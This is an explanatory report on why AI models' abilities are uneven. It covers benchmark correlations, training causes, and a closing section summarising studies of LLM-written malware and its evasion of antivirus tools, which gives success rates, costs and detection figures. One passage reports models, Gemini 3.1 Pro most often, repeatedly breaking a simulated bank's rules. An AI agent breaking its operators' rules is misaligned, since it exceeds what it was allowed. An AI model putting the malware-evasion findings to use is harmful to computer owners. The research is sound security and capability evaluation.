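A model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on others, even though its abilities are uneven. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured this pattern to find out whether safety benchmarks mostly tracked general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, language and mathematics.

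They first rescaled each test so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3% of the variance in the scores of 27 base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Researchers call a dimension like this a general factor because it accounts for most of the differences in benchmark scores between models.

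The size of the factor follows almost directly from the correlations between the tests, which averaged 0.675 for the chat models. If every pair of *b* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*b* of the variance. With 12 tests and *r* = 0.675, that is 70.2%, very close to the published figure.

This evidence is historical, and it covers models of very different sizes, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. That range probably raised the correlations, because a tiny model does badly on nearly everything. One score may be a weaker guide to another among today's leading models, which are much closer in overall strength.

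Even with a correlation of 0.675, one test score predicts another only roughly. If the relationship is linear, the first score accounts for about 46% of the variance in the second. Predicting the second score from the first would still produce errors about three-quarters as large as guessing the average every time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses the same regularity to put models on one scale. It gives each model a single ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. This is useful for tracking progress over time, but a single score doesn't show which tasks a model does well or badly.

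### Correlated scores and uneven profiles

A general factor and a jagged profile are compatible because they compare different things. A correlation describes whether the models that do better on one task also do better on another, while a profile compares one model's results across tasks. In this invented example, three models take tests of task A and task B:

| | Task A | Task B | *J* if people average 70 on both tasks | *J* if people average 70 on A and 30 on B |
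|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 50 | 1 | 0 |

The models' scores on tasks A and B correlate perfectly, and one factor accounts for all the differences between the models, yet every model scores 40 points lower on B than on A. Principal component analysis can't detect this gap because it first subtracts the average score on each task, which removes any weakness that all the models share.

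The last two columns use an assumed standard deviation of 20 for people's scores on each task. If people find the tasks equally easy, all three models are jagged. If people also score 40 points lower on task B, the models are smooth and B is the harder task. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the models are jagged.

The correlation helps with prediction. Someone who knew these three models' results could predict that a fourth model with 80 on task A would get about 40 on task B, but a user who had seen only the fourth model's score on A and thought B was just as easy would expect 80 on B.

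Some abilities don't follow the general factor. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on seven basic skills for 15 recent models. Across these models, knowledge and reasoning correlate at about 0.82, but reasoning and the ability to follow exact instructions about content and format correlate at about −0.49. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 share the highest reasoning score, 74.0, but have the two lowest scores for following instructions, 63.4 and 63.5. MiniMax M3 has the highest instruction score, 83.0, but scores only 26.8 for understanding what a task requires, while every other model scores above 54.

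Fifteen models are too few to establish a trade-off between reasoning and following instructions. Without the two Claude models, the correlation is about −0.06, so it is safer to conclude that the two skills were unrelated in this group. Either way, a single score for general ability would poorly predict whether one of these models would follow exact formatting rules.

### Predicting an untested task from nearby ones

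A user deciding whether to trust a model on a new task usually doesn't have a table of other models' results. The natural approach is to go by how the model did on similar tasks. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses when this works.

He places tasks along a line, so that similar tasks are close together. The AI knows the correct answers at scattered points on the line and has to estimate the answers in between. The correct answer changes randomly along the line, following the path that mathematicians call Brownian motion, so known answers become less informative with distance. For a task at *x* between known points *a* and *b*, the expected squared error of the best possible estimate is

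*σ*²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at either end of a gap and largest in the middle, where it is 2 for a gap of length 8 and 0.5 for a gap of length 2. Jaggedness therefore appears even though the AI makes the best possible use of what it knows, because the gaps have different lengths.

Gans compares this to a bridge with two repeating spans, a safe one of 2 metres and a dangerous one of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance is on the long spans, so the average that someone crossing the bridge experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly judge the bridge safe if they relied on the 5-metre figure.

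The same thing happens with benchmarks if they sample each gap equally often but users' tasks fall evenly along the line. When the known points are scattered at random, the average gap a user encounters is twice the ordinary average, and so is the expected error. Knowing more points shrinks all the gaps but doesn't change this ratio. With twice as many points on the bridge, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and the longer ones would still make up 80% of the distance. Gans uses this to explain how benchmark scores can improve while surprising failures continue.

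The benefit therefore depends heavily on where the new points go. If a builder adds one support in the middle of the 8-metre span, the spans become 4, 4 and 2 metres, and the average span a user experiences falls from 6.8 to 3.6 metres. If the support goes in the middle of the 2-metre span instead, the spans become 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the user's average falls only to 6.6. The ordinary average is 3.3 metres either way, so a benchmark that counted each span equally would give both repairs the same score.

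A user who knew which tasks a model handled reliably would use it only for those, and could benefit even from a model that was too unreliable to use without that knowledge. In practice, users have to learn this by checking answers. Gans represents their beliefs as a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which each check updates the expected reliability of the task and, by smaller amounts, that of less similar tasks. If reliability changes smoothly across tasks, users can learn a lot about similar tasks from one check. If it changes abruptly, or if tasks differ in many ways at once, they need many more checks. They may also miss later improvements on tasks they have learned to avoid.

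The argument assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about subjects that are common in the training data, they will encounter fewer long gaps, and the benchmark could even be too pessimistic. Placing tasks on a line is also a simplification, although Gans notes that the inspection paradox also occurs when tasks vary in several dimensions.

A more basic problem is deciding which tasks are similar. Explaining a rhyme scheme and writing in it seem similar to people, but GPT-4o managed only the first. A user who assumes two such tasks are similar will become more confident about the second after every success on the first, and only testing the second will correct the mistake. The paper is a theoretical analysis, so it doesn't measure how often users make this mistake with real models.

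### Predictions from capability profiles

Estimating the abilities behind tasks is one way to avoid relying on how similar the tasks look. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres predicts the next jump better than knowing that they cleared 85% of past attempts, because the bars may have been low.

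Two AI models rated how much each of 19,535 benchmark questions demanded of 18 mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. Two abilities were dropped because the raters disagreed about them, and the other 16 were merged into eight groups of abilities that tended to be needed together. A statistical model then used the questions each AI system got right and wrong to estimate how far its ability extended in each group, which is the height of that group's "bar".

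The estimate also depends on how abilities combine. In some tasks a strength can make up for a weakness, while in others the weakest ability limits the result. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes because it recovered the profiles of 20 simulated systems well. But the simulated systems followed the same rule, so this doesn't show that real tasks follow it.

The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had similarly shaped profiles, and their scores varied much more across abilities than across systems. On the study's logarithmic scale, the average estimate was 5.59 for factual knowledge, 4.02 for language, 1.99 for planning actions, 1.22 for reasoning about how to use objects, and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next system scored 2.37.

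The shared shape is only moderate evidence of jaggedness. The researchers defined the demand levels separately for each ability, so a level-4 memory question and a level-4 social question may not be equally hard, and the study has no human scores for comparison. The three weakest abilities were also the hardest to separate statistically from the others. Raw accuracy varied less, from 45.8% on questions involving keeping track of objects to 65.2% on questions involving social understanding. The study doesn't test whether its profiles predict success at real jobs.

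Guo and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They had 15 models act as a bank's customer service agent in τ²-Bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, tools and rules about matters such as identity checks. They then tried to predict each model's task score from its seven basic skills, including knowledge, reasoning and picking out relevant information. They fitted the prediction to the models from all but one developer, then tested it on that developer's models.

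They report the result as *Q*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average of the other models:

| Basis for the prediction | *Q*² | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the other models | 0 | 8.46 |
| Seven basic skills | 0.38 | 6.91 |
| Seven kinds of behaviour during the task | 0.70 | 4.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 4.63 |

The basic skills reduced the average error by less than a fifth. The kinds of behaviour, including planning, choosing actions and recovering from mistakes, were much more informative. But that comparison overstates their advantage, because an automatic process scored the behaviour from the same conversations that produced the task score. A company therefore could not use the behaviour scores to forecast performance before running the agent.

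Guo and colleagues also used the basic skills to predict how well each model would carry out the seven kinds of behaviour overall, and some predictions were far off. They predicted that Gemini 3.1 Pro would come first of the 15 models with 68.5 points, but it scored 54.8 and came second from last. Claude Fable 5 scored 8 points above its prediction, and the other two Claude models also did better than predicted.

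When the researchers split the tasks into two groups, models that did better or worse than predicted in one group tended to do the same in the other, so these differences were not just luck with particular tasks. They also restarted three models from identical points in past conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly broke the bank's rules, GLM-5.2 did so less often, and Claude Fable 5 only occasionally. Adding an instruction to check the requirements before acting didn't change this order.

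The study covers only one kind of work, and some of the basic skill scores came from public results that used different settings, which would weaken any prediction. PACE, a 2026 study by Song and colleagues that Guo and colleagues cite, is more encouraging. It found that a small set of ordinary test questions could predict models' overall scores on agent benchmarks. Predicting an overall score is easier than predicting performance on one task, because a model's unexpected strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in the average. A bank choosing an agent needs to predict performance on specific tasks. A trial of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the bank's own tasks would have revealed a problem that the model's knowledge and reasoning scores did not.

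## Why does a model become strong at one task and weak at a similar one?

Most explanations of uneven ability start with training. A model learns from the text its developers collect and the tasks they have it practise, and neither evenly covers what people later ask it to do. Outsiders can't inspect everything a large model was trained on, so the clearest example comes from a small model.

### A small model and a sliding puzzle

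In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. A player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each puzzle and its solution as a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each move, and a full stop at the end. He then trained the model to predict the next symbol in those solutions, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word.

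The model solved 99.9% of new random boards. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model had trained on a million.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from completion. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It also failed on a finished board, where it only had to stop. The model assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence did not indicate the errors.

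The cause was the training set. Random boards are well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million of them would usually include none. But the model had plenty of experience with nearly finished boards reached through a list of moves, because every solution has to pass through one of the two boards that are one move from completion. It therefore made the right last move after a long list of earlier ones in almost all 3,000 tests. Unlike a person, who can recognise a finished puzzle wherever it appears, the model failed when a nearly finished board came at the start of the line, where its training data had scrambled ones.

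Training on a specific task can matter more than general ability. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four general-purpose language models the 8-puzzle, a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, and didn't let them run code. Even when a separate program listed the valid moves, none of the models solved a single puzzle.

Bhatia's example is extreme because his training set contained one kind of line and almost no easy boards. A large model's training text contains easy and hard examples of most things, so missing data can't fully explain its failures at easy tasks. Researchers have also looked at how common each kind of example is.

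### Common and rare text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that next-word prediction leaves a model better at common tasks and at answers that look like common text. This should happen even when the task has one correct answer and commonness is irrelevant. They tested the idea on GPT-4:

| Task | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher (likely or unlikely sentence as the answer) | 51% | 13% |
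| Reversing a list of words (likely or unlikely sentence as the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin (common or rare version of the rules) | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also failed to decode a message written in a rare version of a cipher. The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 gave a fluent sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse.

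Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectations, shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the coded letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. Dividing 100 by 20 gives odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong sentence. If the model works through the letters one at a time and strengthens the evidence to 1,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 for the right sentence.

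Models that reason in steps before answering should therefore depend less on how common a task or its answer is, and an early test found that they do. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, almost as reliably as from the first letter. But its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", it was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse. Newer models may have reduced these gaps further.

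The car-wash errors also fit this explanation, because the models' preference for walking followed nearly the same curve as it did for an ordinary short trip. Potemkin understanding may fit too, since many textbooks define a rhyme scheme in similar words, while a model writing a new verse has to find new words that satisfy the definition. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the best models are now excellent at research-level mathematics, which is much rarer in text than everyday errands.

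### Letters inside tokens

Software divides text into tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words, and gives the model a number for each token instead of its letters. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", the number for "berry" doesn't show that it contains two r's. The model has to learn this indirectly from other text, such as spelling lists. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) found that a model's initial representation of a token doesn't fully contain its letters, and that later layers gradually reconstruct them.

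Tokenization, which splits text into chunks before the model processes it, may explain why a model that writes fluent essays miscounts letters, but the evidence is mixed. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven older models on short words. On average, they counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but found the position of its last occurrence only 32% of the time. If tokenization caused most of the counting errors, accuracy should depend on how a word is split. But the correlation between counting accuracy and the number of tokens averaged only −0.05, compared with −0.31 for the number of times the letter appeared. Tokenization mattered more for finding a letter's position. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, accuracy on that task fell as the token containing the letter got longer, but the correlation was only about −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variance.

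All seven models used tokens, so these correlations can't show how well a model would do if it received single letters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) note in *SubTokenTest* that even models built without tokens have trouble with such tasks.

Hou and colleagues also tested practical tasks that depend on individual characters. In one, a model had to turn a text into a log of keystrokes. In another, it had to work out the final text from such a log. The table compares two ordinary models with two that reason before answering:

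| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to keystrokes | 86% | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Keystrokes to text | 0% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Tokens used | 21 | 2,102 | 22 | 1,011 |

The two tasks seem about equally easy to a person, yet GPT-4 scored 90% on one and 0% on the other. Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of keeping track of deleted letters rather than from tokenization, since the ordinary models answered almost immediately. The reasoning models spelled the words out first, which nearly removed the gap but used 50 to 100 times as many tokens. Reducing o4-mini's reasoning effort from high to low cut its accuracy at restoring text with substituted characters from 47% to 20%. But accuracy eventually fell as the models' reasoning grew longer.

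Developers can also address the problem in training. *StochasTok* (Sims and Foster, 2025) randomly splits tokens into smaller pieces so that a model encounters the same word in several forms. This improved letter counting and similar skills, and it also worked when applied to existing models through extra training.

### What developers put in the data

Developers' choices can produce a strength that users don't expect. Karpathy's example is chess, at which GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes him as saying that users are "slightly at the mercy of whatever the labs are doing", including whatever they "happen to put into the mix". The quotation comes from a talk in April 2026. (Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, also published a written version, but he notes that a language model produced it.)

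OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) confirms part of this explanation. It states that GPT-4's original training data included chess games written as lists of moves, and only games by players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Willison (2024) observed that no other company's models had shown any talent for chess, and thought these games explained the difference.

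The chess games may explain the improvement, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. OpenAI has not published an experiment comparing GPT-4 with an otherwise identical model trained without the games.

Training data can also make a model's ability uneven across problems of the same kind. Mitchell describes a programming benchmark where GPT-4 did exceptionally well on questions published before its 2021 training cutoff but much worse on later ones. The older questions were probably in its training data.

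Companies also put more effort into some abilities than others. Willison (2026) quotes a post in which Karpathy gives both this effort and verifiable rewards as reasons for the rapid progress in coding. Business customers value coding, so the largest share of a company's staff works on it. Because coding has both advantages, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

### Practice with an automatic check

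Imitating text is one way to learn a task, and practising it is another. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works by practice. In a common form of the method, training on a programming problem goes like this:

1. The model writes several solutions, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
2. A program runs each solution against a set of tests and gives it 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails.
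3. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in better-than-average solutions more likely and those in worse ones less likely.

If two of eight solutions pass, the average is 0.25. The algorithm therefore gives the two successes a weight of +0.75 and the six failures a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

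Practice therefore favours tasks that a model can already do occasionally. If it succeeds one time in ten, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is less than 1%. A modest difference in difficulty between two similar tasks could become a large difference in performance, because the model gets useful feedback on only one of them.

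In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy lists three conditions for this kind of practice. The model has to be able to start again, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Code and mathematics meet all three. Planning a company launch does not, because one attempt could take a year and its success would depend on many things besides the plan. A model's skill at such tasks has to come from imitation or carry over from other tasks.

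Developers want a checker that works for every kind of task. According to The Decoder, rumours of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI circulated in summer 2025, but the company had released nothing concrete by April 2026.

Training with automatic checks also creates gaps within a subject, because the checks reward only what they measure. A program that passes every test gets full marks even if no one else can understand it. Similarly, in security, a test can more easily show that an exploit works than that a patch has broken nothing.

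### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

Training can improve a model at tasks it wasn't trained on, and models would be far more uneven if it didn't. DeepSeek's models provide some evidence of this. The company built R1 from the same base model as V3 and trained it with reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. In Hou and colleagues' tests, V3 scored 0% at turning keystrokes into text, while R1 scored 94%. At hiding sensitive numbers in a document, such as phone numbers, V3 scored 54% and R1 scored 96%. DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 on either task, though outsiders can't check every problem used in training.

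R1 had learned to write out intermediate steps, which helps with many tasks. Training another model to imitate this habit was less effective. DeepSeek trained a smaller Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on R1's written reasoning, and Hou and colleagues compared it with the ordinary version of the same size. The model trained on R1's reasoning scored higher at turning text into keystrokes (42% versus 13%) but lower at restoring text with substituted characters (1% versus 12%). Both scored 0% at turning keystrokes back into text.

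Writing out steps also helps little if the model misreads the image, which may be why longer reasoning didn't help Qwen 3-VL read clocks. If a model mistakes the position of the hour hand, it will still get the wrong time, however careful its arithmetic is afterwards.

Stronger evidence of transfer comes from computer security. Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, its 2026 model, in the security skills it became known for, and that those skills came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a model can become very good at a specialised task that its developer didn't target, which a simple version of Karpathy's explanation would not predict.

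However, the claim is compatible with a broader version. Finding a flaw in a program requires many of the skills used in debugging, which developers train heavily. A model can also run an exploit to see whether it works, as it can with a programming exercise. The word "explicitly" also leaves unclear how much security material was in the ordinary training text. Anthropic's statement is first-hand, since only the company knows what it trained, but it is not an experiment, which would require removing the security material, retraining the model and measuring the difference.

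### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a mathematical theory that covers several of these causes. Each training step changes the model's parameters to reduce its errors, and the change may affect some capabilities more than others. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the size of a step's immediate effect on capability *i*. That capability's share of the step is

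*E<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p<sub>m</sub>*)

where *m* is the number of capabilities. The total budget, *B*, is the combined length of all the steps. Multiplying each step's length by capability *i*'s share, and adding up the results, gives *W<sub>i</sub>*, the part of the budget that went to that capability. The parts always add up to *B*.

Shu and Wei conclude that if *W<sub>i</sub>* is very uneven, the gains in capability will be uneven too. They also conclude that, with a fixed budget, giving more to one capability leaves less for the others, unless they share enough structure to make up for it. They measure jaggedness as the variance of the gains, with no comparison to people, so their measure differs from Morris and colleagues' index.

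The trade-off depends heavily on that exception. If ten tasks all rely on the same skill, a training step that improves the skill improves all ten in full, but the formula gives each task only a tenth of the step. The theory defines the shares so that they add up to 1, which doesn't mean that the abilities compete.

The theory handles this by assuming that a step's combined effect on all the capabilities can't exceed its length times a fixed number, *β*. If ten tasks share one skill, *β* has to be ten times as large as it is for one task. The limit on total gains is then also ten times as high, so every task can improve fully. It therefore matters how much real abilities overlap, which the theory leaves open.

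A more serious problem is that the first conclusion fails in a simple case. Suppose training gives capability A two units of the budget and capability B one unit, and A improves by 1 per unit while B improves by 2. Both gain 2, so the variance of the gains is zero. This example satisfies the theory's assumptions, with lower and upper limits of 1 and 2 on the gain per unit. Yet under the theorem, the variance must be at least 0.25, apart from an error term that disappears when the steps are small. The proof derives a minimum gain for each capability and then uses it as a minimum difference between the gains, which doesn't follow.

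The theory also assumes that no training step makes any capability worse. This excludes forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another. The imitator's low score on substituted characters may be an example of forgetting.

Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they make predictions that others could test. One is that an uneven distribution early in training should predict uneven abilities later. Another is that adding a training objective for a neglected ability should improve that ability. The second prediction is more plausible, and StochasTok is a modest example of it. But that prediction would also be true if abilities did not compete for a budget.

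### Which gaps are likely to last?

Gaps that come from missing data should be the easiest to close. Adding nearly finished boards to Bhatia's training set would probably teach his model to solve them. Letter counting should be similarly easy to fix, since developers can change how words are split, have the model spell words out, or give it a program that counts letters. However, developers have to notice a gap before they can fix it.

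Errors that favour common text may become less frequent without disappearing. Step-by-step reasoning reduces them, but it takes longer and costs more, so a company may limit it in a fast or cheap product. The same model could then be reliable in one product and make elementary mistakes in another.

Tasks that are hard to check automatically will probably lag the longest. Mollick's remaining complaints about Fable 5.2 concerned taste and judgement, which no program can score reliably. Developers can use people or another model as the judge, but people are slow, and a model trained on another model's scores may learn that model's biases.

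The main disagreement is about transfer. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports failures by several 2025 models on tasks including a sliding puzzle. The essay accepts that training on those tasks would fix the failures, but argues that such simple tasks shouldn't need their own training, and that a model that does need it may be unable to handle anything truly new. On this view, training can close each gap without fixing the underlying weakness. Sutskever has similarly remarked that models generalise much worse than people.

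Anthropic's account of Mythos is evidence against the strongest form of this view, but security is close to coding, where developers have focused. A better test would be to leave a family of tasks, and everything that closely resembles them, out of training and measure whether the model improves at those tasks as it improves at others. If it did, developers could expect many gaps to close without working on each one. Only the developers know their training data well enough to run that test on their best models.

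## Does a model that can write malware also detect it?

The ability to write malware is weaker evidence of the ability to detect it in a language model than in a human programmer. A programmer who can write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would probably recognise someone else's ransomware on reading the code. But experiments on language tasks, facts and mathematics have found that models can be better at producing something than at recognising it, or the reverse.

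### Producing something and recognising it

West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, such as summarising an article or continuing a conversation. Each task had one version that involved writing an answer and another that involved picking the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse than people at picking. Both models showed this pattern on seven sets.

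The hypothesis compares models with people. If *g* is performance at generating answers and *u* is performance at understanding them, it predicts that

*g*(human) = *g*(model) ⟹ *u*(human) − *u*(model) > *ε*

where *ε* is a reasonably large margin. A model can therefore fit the pattern even if it picks answers more accurately than it writes them, as long as a person who wrote equally well would pick much more accurately still.

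The gap depended on how obviously wrong the other options were. GPT-4 always picked the right summary of an article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did about equally well with both. The difficulty of detecting malware also depends on the alternatives, since ransomware is easier to tell from a photo viewer than from a backup program that also encrypts files.

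Those two models are now old, and later work found large differences between models. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether that output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering, did so only about 1.5% of the time. But o3-mini was less consistent on another task. When it had to answer new questions, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then grade those answers, about a third of its grades differed from the expected ones.

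Models can also be better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight open models were trained on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a stated answer was correct before they could supply it. Further training on unrelated facts sharply reduced their ability to supply the answers, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which have received different amounts of coverage online.

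Recognition was ahead of generation but still unreliable. Models trained on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an extreme case. A small model trained to recognise routes that pass through every point of a network once and return to the start did so accurately, but it could not produce a single correct route.

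Davidson and colleagues group such gaps by what a model has to check. A model may need less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to recall it, and checking the solution to a puzzle can take far less computation than finding one. Good prose and paintings are easier to recognise than to produce, but no one can measure their quality objectively. Malware detection doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. A malware writer knows what the program is supposed to do and can run it to check, but a detector has to work out what an unfamiliar program does and then whether the computer's owner would want that.

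Practice at one task also doesn't reliably improve the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. One copy of each model practised solving the problems and another practised judging whether its own solutions were right. All the copies then judged solutions that a different model had written:

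| Accuracy at judging solutions | Before training | After practice at solving | After practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Practice at solving problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement and worsened the middle one's. It helped the largest model's judgement nearly as much as practice at judging did, so the lack of transfer may be partly a weakness of very small models.

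Transfer in the other direction was stronger. The copies trained only on judging solved about as many problems as those trained on solving (38.4% versus 38.9% for the largest model), and the largest used about a quarter as much text. If this also happened in security, training a model to recognise malware could make it better at writing malware. However, the study covers only mathematics, where every answer is clearly right or wrong.

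### Does the malware that models write work?

Studies of malware writing usually measure whether the code works and whether detection tools miss it. Early results on whether the code works were mixed. The survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote existing malware of four types into 400 variants, 211 of which compiled into working programs.

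The security company Netskope tested how reliably such code runs on different computers. It asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 for scripts that could tell whether they were on a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* gives the number of correct results:

| Where the script ran | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
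|---|---|---|
| VMware virtual machine | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Physical computer | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because a script that always reported a physical computer would score 20 out of 20 there and zero in the other two rows. On the two virtual machines together, GPT-4's scripts were right only 13 times in 40. Netskope concluded in *the future of malware is llm powered* that relying on models from 2023 and earlier for this kind of code was "operationally ineffective". TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* reports that GPT-5's code was much better, especially on the cloud machines where the older models had failed.

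In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a recent model can write working malware. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for stealing files, each made of four parts, and tested them on a practice system. Other copies of Claude wrote tests for the first three parts, and an ordinary program tested the finished malware. When a part failed, the model received the error and tried again.

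The researchers collected 100 working programs under each of two conditions. In the first, they described only what the program had to do, and in the second, they also asked for code that differed from earlier versions. These totals don't measure Claude's success rate, because the process continued until it had 100 working programs. The number of retries is more informative, and 79 programs needed none under the first condition, compared with 63 under the second. Each finished program cost between $0.41 and $0.73 on average, assuming Anthropic's discount for repeated text.

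Small models that run on an ordinary computer did far worse, even though they had to write only the first of the four parts. Five of the seven never produced a working version, and the best succeeded in 126 of 2,480 attempts, or 5.1%.

These tests are still far from a real attack, in which the attacker also has to get the program onto other people's computers, make it run on systems that may differ from the test computer, and keep it working after defenders respond. Hortea and colleagues explicitly left out how the program would reach a victim. Netskope's scripts also show how much results can vary between machines, so one successful run on a test computer doesn't establish that the code would work reliably in a campaign.

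### Do detection tools miss it?

The evidence on evasion is harder to compare, because each study used different tools and counted success differently. In *LLMalMorph*, Akil and colleagues (2025) used an openly available model to produce 618 variants of ten pieces of Windows malware. They submitted the variants to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products. Fewer products flagged the variant than the original in 449 cases, or 73%.

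Detections fell by an average of 31% for one simple piece of malware and 10% to 15% for three more complex ones, so most remained. If 50 products had flagged an original, a fall of 10% to 15% would leave 43 to 45 still flagging it. An experienced person also had to fix the variants that would not compile. In the four samples the researchers checked, at least 66% of the variants that evaded detection still did what the original did, so up to a third may have evaded it partly because they no longer worked properly.

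*From Large Language Models to Adversarial Malware*, by He, Yan and colleagues, reports a much higher figure. On average, 12 antivirus products missed 89.92% of 500 altered files, and even the best product missed about 80%. But all 500 had already evaded another detector, so they are an unrepresentative sample. The study also gives no results for the unaltered files, so the alterations may not have caused all the misses.

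The model in that experiment didn't write malware either, but chose from seven changes that the researchers had prepared. One older method that used no language model evaded the first detector slightly more often (99.2% versus 98.6%), although it damaged some files and needed more than three times as many queries. The 89.92% is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the antivirus products than of a model's skill at writing malware.

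Hortea and colleagues found almost the opposite. They never needed more than three signatures, which are fixed patterns of code that a scanner can search for, to catch all 100 programs from either condition. Yet when they asked for variety, software that groups similar programs could not assign 88% to 93% of the code samples to any group for three of the four parts.

The researchers tested the signatures on the same programs they had derived them from, which gave the signatures an advantage. Some of the shared patterns came from the experiment's design, which gave every program the same four-part structure. A fairer test would use signatures from one set of programs to detect new malicious programs among harmless software. Still, the result shows that it means little to say a program "evades detection" without saying which detector it evades.

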